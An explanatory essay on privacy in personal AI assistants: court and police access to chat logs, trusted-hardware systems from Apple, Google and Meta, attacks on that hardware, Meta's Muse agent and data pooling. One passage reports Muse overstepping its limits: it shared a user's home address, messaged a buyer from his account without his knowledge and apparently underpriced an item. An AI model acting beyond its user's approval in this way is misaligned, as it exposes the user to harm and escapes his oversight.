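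Regulators can demand internal records that researchers never see. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years and of failing to delete some transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, so the allegations never went to trial.

### Courts, police and governments

A court can order a provider to keep conversations it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The users whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the case.

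OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The judge later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The case shows that a court can override a company's deletion policy when it decides that someone else needs the records, even if the purpose is not surveillance.

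Police requests are usually narrower. In a murder investigation in Arkansas, prosecutors sought recordings from a suspect's Echo, and Amazon resisted until the suspect consented in 2017. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant seeking a user's data from OpenAI. A suspect in an investigation of a child abuse website had told an undercover agent in a chat about prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators asked OpenAI who had entered the prompts, but they had enough other information to identify him without the company's help.

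The police already had the words and asked the provider to identify the user who wrote them, which reverses the usual order of a search. A provider that stores readable conversations can answer such a request about any of its users.

OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from only 132 accounts. Those figures predate personal agents, which hold far more than a list of chats. They also reveal little about requests from intelligence agencies, because US law allows companies to publish the number of national security requests only in broad ranges.

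None of these cases resembles the political control that Russell feared. The police were investigating particular crimes, and the newspaper was pursuing a copyright claim. No well-documented case seems to show a government using an assistant's records to reward, punish or steer its citizens. Such use could easily happen without becoming public, especially in a country where officials don't need a warrant and companies can't publish the requests they receive.

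There is better evidence that officials have tried to use chatbots for surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts with suspected links to Chinese government entities after their users asked ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media. This fits Russell's warning that software which understands language makes surveillance cheaper. The targets were people posting online, and the information did not come from their assistants.

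### Disclosure to other people

An assistant can also reveal its user's information to strangers. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared through a link, then withdrew the feature after public criticism. They found that Amazon's chatbot also made shared chats searchable, though without the user's name.

Personal agents can expose private information in a new way, because they talk to other people on the user's behalf. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, according to KSL, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, without Robb's knowledge, saying, "Yep, I'm here!"

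He later learned that he had caused part of this himself by choosing "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile and by including the pickup address in a template for replying to buyers. He had assumed Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Muse also seemed to offer another item for $100 less than his minimum price, and Meta acknowledged that error.

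One case can't show how often this happens, and this one became news because it was alarming. But it does show a risk that encryption would not remove. Muse needed the address to arrange a pickup, and the buyer would eventually need it too. But Muse disclosed it too soon and acted without Robb's approval, and both could have happened even if the provider had seen none of the data.

### Use and trust

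Russell predicted that people would trust an assistant only if its primary obligation was to them. The growth of Meta's Muse agent is weak evidence that people trust it, or that they don't care. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But setting up an account takes little trust, and the total includes anyone who tried Muse once without giving it access to anything. The number of people who connect their email or bank account, and leave it connected, would be more informative.

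Surveys suggest that many people use AI they do not trust. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and co-authors at the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly in their products.

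Russell would expect low trust in products whose makers have mixed motives, but these surveys asked about AI in general and did not compare assistants that put their users first with assistants that don't. Trust also depends on what people believe about a product, and those beliefs may be wrong. If Alexa's owners did not know that Amazon used their interactions for advertising, they could not have taken that into account.

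Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after the buyer came to his house. He said he might turn it back on once Meta had improved it, and he began testing a rival agent.

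## Assistants designed to keep data from the companies that run them

A few developers have set out to build assistants whose providers can't read what users tell them. The most direct way is to run everything on a device the user owns. Two early projects tried this before large language models made it harder.

### Snips and Almond

Snips, a startup founded in Paris in 2013, made voice assistants that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. Alice Coucke and co-authors at the company explained the design in 2018. The device turned speech into text and text into a command, such as dimming the kitchen lights, and sent neither the recording nor the words to Snips. The company therefore had no customer recordings to learn from, so it had crowd workers write sentences that people might say to each assistant and trained its models on those. The models could be small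 because each covered a narrow subject such as music or lighting.

The speaker maker Sonos bought Snips in November 2019 for about $37 million and soon shut down the tools that hobbyists had used to build their own assistants. Sonos Voice Control, released in 2022, still processes commands on the speaker but does little besides control music.

Almond, a more ambitious assistant from Monica Lam's research group at Stanford University, let users connect email, social media and household devices and give commands that combined them, as Giovanni Campagna and co-authors described in 2017. Passwords and personal data could stay on the user's phone or home server. Users pooled knowledge about services, but not about each other, in Thingpedia, an open library of instructions for operating each service and examples of how people ask for it. However, the program that interpreted commands usually ran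 on a Stanford server, so the wording of a request could still leave the device. Stanford renamed the assistant Genie in 2021, and it never became widely used.

Neither assistant had nearly as much information about a user's life as Russell describes. Using that much information well takes a much larger model, which usually has to run in a data center.

### One request through trusted hardware

Since 2024 the large companies have mostly turned to trusted hardware. Computers routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but normally have to decrypt it to work on it. Whoever runs the machine can then read its memory, according to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Trusted hardware encrypts an isolated area of memory and keeps the keys inside the processor, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read that area.

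Suppose someone asks WhatsApp to summarize their unread messages. WhatsApp's ordinary encryption prevents Meta, its owner, from reading messages, but the summary requires a model on Meta's servers. Meta handles such requests with a system called Private Processing:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a real user without showing which one. Another company relays the traffic, so Meta doesn't see the phone's internet address.
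2. The server sends an attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the chip. It contains a "measurement," a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The phone looks for this fingerprint in a ledger kept by a third party, and refuses to continue if it isn't there.
3. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that it shares with the isolated area of that server. Meta does not have the key, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).
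4. The model writes the summary inside the isolated area, which encrypts it and sends it back.
5. The server deletes the messages and the summary.

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that the software is safe. It also covers only what the chip measured, so if the server loads a settings file after the measurement, someone could use that file to change the program's behavior without changing its fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure all critical data and never to trust anything unmeasured.

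The user still has to trust several parties. AMD and Nvidia make the chips that WhatsApp's system uses, and a flaw in either could expose the messages. Someone competent must have read the software that the fingerprint identifies. The relay company must not help Meta match requests to people. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, which checks the attestation, and an altered app could skip the check.

Secure multiparty computation fails if the servers' operators collude. Trusted hardware can fail without collusion, because one machine holds the readable message in an isolated area that someone may break into. But it gives the user an answer at nearly normal speed. In a 2024 test of Nvidia's H100 chip, the protection slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, while fully encrypted computation can take minutes per token.

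Even when the hardware works, the operator can still see which model a customer uses, when requests arrive and how much data they contain, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Over months, timing alone might reveal when someone sleeps or travels, if the operator can tell whose requests they are. The anonymous credentials and the relay are meant to prevent the operator from linking requests to a person.

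### Apple, Google and Meta compared

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. An iPhone handles simpler requests itself and sends harder ones to servers that use Apple's own chips and delete the data after answering. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, so its staff have no ordinary way to access the servers. It also publishes the servers' software for outsiders to inspect and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

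Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for suggestions and recording summaries on its Pixel phones. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group found a timing weakness that might be used to identify users under some conditions, which Google considered low risk. It concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposure unless the company as a whole decided to expose the data. The system therefore protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against a government that can compel the company.

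Meta first used Private Processing in WhatsApp in 2025, and on May 13, 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to Meta's chatbot through the same system (PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, 2026). Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, says the feature sets a new standard for confidential AI but notes that outsiders can still verify it only in part.

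An assistant that should remember its user has to store data, whereas one that only writes a summary can delete everything afterwards. In September 2026 Meta announced an extension of Private Processing to its AI glasses, which can recall earlier conversations and moments. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the isolated area encrypts the information with a key from the user before Meta stores it. When the glasses need the information again, the user's device sends the key to another server that has passed the attestation check. The search also takes place inside the isolated area, because with an ordinary encrypted database Meta could see when and how often someone consulted particular records.

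This system is the most similar of these to Russell's assistant because it can keep a long record of someone's life on a company's servers while giving the company only encrypted data, if the design works.

| System | What it hides | From whom | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Requests and replies | Apple and its administrators | Any researcher, using the published software |
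| Google's Private AI Compute | Requests and replies | Outsiders and individual Google employees | NCC Group, which Google hired |
| Meta's Private Processing in WhatsApp | Messages sent for AI features, and the replies | Meta, WhatsApp and the relay company | The phone, using a third-party ledger; Trail of Bits, which audited it |
| Meta's Private Processing for AI glasses | Requests, replies and stored history | Meta and the operators of its cloud computers | The glasses, using a public ledger |

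### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the kind of chips these systems depend on. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. The team used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the team showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. A month earlier, another group described Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 device to bypass Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory.

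Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and trust it to guard the building, but it is much less reassuring for customers who want protection from the company itself.

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026, needed no physical access. An attacker who controlled the software running a server could interfere with a protected area on AMD chips. The researchers recovered a secret key and gained administrator rights inside that area. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and issued updates. A software flaw like this is easier to fix than a physical weakness, but users have to rely on the provider to install the update, or on the attestation to show that the provider hasn't.

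None of these teams reported breaking into Apple's, Google's or Meta's services. Apple uses its own chips, so the attacks don't carry over directly, but WhatsApp's system uses the AMD and Nvidia technologies that TEE.fail targeted. Meta's relay and anonymous credentials partly defend against such attacks by hiding who is asking, so someone who has broken one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. For the glasses, Pogorelec describes a requirement that an attacker shouldn't be able to target one user without attempting to compromise the whole system. This would seriously hinder a state that wants one dissident's conversations, but would help less against a state that wants everyone's and can order the company to cooperate.

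### Muse at launch

Muse started with weaker protection. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others but has separate files and memory. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the machine stores the user's data and passwords, and sends out "limited data" when necessary for inference and telemetry (reports on how the software is performing). This could still be a lot of data, because a model can't answer a question about an email without receiving the relevant text.

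A separate program called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when necessary. Muse can use passwords without seeing them. These measures mainly protect users from strangers, each other and the agent's mistakes. They don't prevent Meta from accessing users' Muse data. Company policy bars this, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged at the launch that it would be technically possible.

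Meta had trouble even keeping users separated from one another. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, drew on internal posts and an anonymous employee. Engineers had found several flaws, at least one of which might have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive Meta databases. Repairs began on August 27, less than two weeks before Muse came out. The employee called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive breach was inevitable. That is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, and Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual for a major product. He reports no theft of users' data through these flaws.

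At the launch, Meta (2026) promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year." It would encrypt the entire virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta could not access it. Meta is developing it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, and plans to use trusted hardware, let selected security firms audit the source code, and publish a log of the software. The trusted hardware would also limit the damage from an escape like the ones Koebler describes, because it is designed to keep a virtual machine's memory unreadable even to someone who controls the computer running it.

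Meta does not seem to have released the confidential version by early December 2026, though it has a few weeks left before its deadline. Muse reached the European Union on December 7 with the standard virtual machine and with training on users' interactions switched on, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Users can turn training off, and Meta says the training excludes interactions that contain private messages such as emails.

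### Whether assistants need pooled data

Russell thought an assistant that couldn't pool information from many users would probably not be very useful. Several providers now do without their customers' private requests, as Snips did from the start. Apple says it does not train its main language models on users' private data or their interactions. Cohere says it cannot train on the text its encrypted service handles, because it never has that text in readable form.

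These products show that a provider can build a working assistant without reading its users' requests, but not that it can do so without pooling information from many people. Apple's and Cohere's models were trained on enormous collections of text written by other people, and Snips relied on crowd workers. Most of these people were not the assistants' users, and those who wrote web pages generally had no say in how their text was used.

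Russell gave two reasons for pooling users' data. The first was that an assistant has to learn about people in general, which it can mostly do from public text. The second was that it should learn from people who resemble its user. A large model may be able to use its general knowledge and the user's own records to infer much of what those people's data would teach it. No published test seems to compare the same personal agent with and without data from its users, so it is unknown how much worse an assistant is without that data. Apple postponed a more personal version of Siri in March 2025, but its slow progress proves little either way, because Apple differs from its rivals in many ways besides its policy on training.

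Apple also pools some information from users' devices. In April 2025 it described a method for improving its writing tools in which it generates artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device picks the representation closest to its owner's recent emails and reports the choice with random noise added. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what Apple can learn about any one person while letting it learn from the totals what real emails tend to be like.

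Google has combined pooling with trusted hardware. In 2025 it reported a way to find Indonesian words missing from its phone keyboard. Phones encrypted words people had typed, software in an isolated area counted them, and Google received only the common ones, again with differential privacy. This is very close to what Russell proposed, except that a chip, instead of secure multiparty computation, keeps the data secret during the calculation.

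So Russell's second claim holds up better if it is about learning from many people rather than from an assistant's own users. Apple and Google have shown that companies that do want to use their users' data can learn some useful things without collecting readable records.

### Adoption without a law

Russell left open whether providers would adopt privacy technology without legislation. Apple, Google and Meta have all adopted some, apparently without being legally required to. Their motives are partly commercial. Fried (2026) argues in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* that the winner of the race to build assistants will have to reassure people who are handing over their emails, finances and health data. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg promised that the company would offer agents people could trust with all their personal content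 because nobody else could access it.

But most of this protection covers particular features or optional modes. Meta first released Muse, which handles far more sensitive material than a message summary, in the version whose data it can technically read. The companies were also under legal pressure. Meta had already paid a $5 billion privacy penalty in the United States in 2019, and PPC Land notes that it faced legal and regulatory pressure in several jurisdictions when it announced Incognito Chat. The record therefore can't show what providers would have done without that pressure.

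Barczentewicz points out that keeping data from the provider also makes it harder to personalize advertising and to run safety systems that rely on people reviewing conversations. He thinks Meta was right to accept both drawbacks. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali disputes that safety requires broad access to users' data and argues that technical controls give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Software can do some of the safety checking where the data already are. In Muse, for example, separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of danger.

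No law in the European Union or the United States seems to require a provider to prevent itself from accessing its users' data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest. Article 25 requires companies to build in data protection, and Article 32 lists encryption as a possible security measure, but both let a company weigh the cost and the risk. A company can comply and still read the data it stores, provided it has a legal basis. The preamble to the EU's AI Act goes further toward Russell's idea by mentioning technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that AI systems can be trained without copying raw records. But it lists this only as a possible measure, and a preamble is not binding by itself.

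In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that falsely promises it can't read users' data takes a legal risk that it could avoid by promising less.

Governments have also opposed this kind of protection. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. A similar order could target an assistant's stored memories, and a provider that couldn't comply might have to weaken the product or leave the market.

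### Influence and bystanders

Hiding data doesn't stop an assistant from steering its user, so it matters how the provider makes money. Muse has no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Fried reports that Zuckerberg instead expects to profit eventually from a small fee on transactions. Replacing ads with a fee removes one reason to collect data, but it gives Meta a reason to encourage purchases or favor sellers who pay more. There is no evidence that Muse does this. Aguirre and colleagues wanted a loyal assistant to avoid this kind of conflict of interest, and Meta could build such steering into the software before receiving any user's data.

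Encryption may even make steering harder to detect, since only the user would see the recommendations, and one user can't tell whether thousands of others are being steered the same way. Attestation helps somewhat if the provider publishes the software, because outsiders can then look for an instruction to favor certain shops. But a preference can also come from training, in which case it is stored among billions of parameters and doesn't appear in any line of code. To detect it, researchers would have to test the published model with many invented users, much as Iqbal and colleagues did with smart speakers.

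This protection does even less for people other than the owner. A key that only the owner holds would keep Muse's files on the owner's friends and relatives from Meta, but it wouldn't let those people see, correct or delete the information in them.

AI glasses extend the problem to strangers. Alan Butler, director of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried that this kind of protection does nothing about the spread of everyday devices with built-in cameras and microphones. Meta's glasses have a light to warn people nearby. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that Meta promises the light will come on when the glasses save photos or video to the owner's gallery, but does not promise this whenever the camera or microphone is supplying an AI service.
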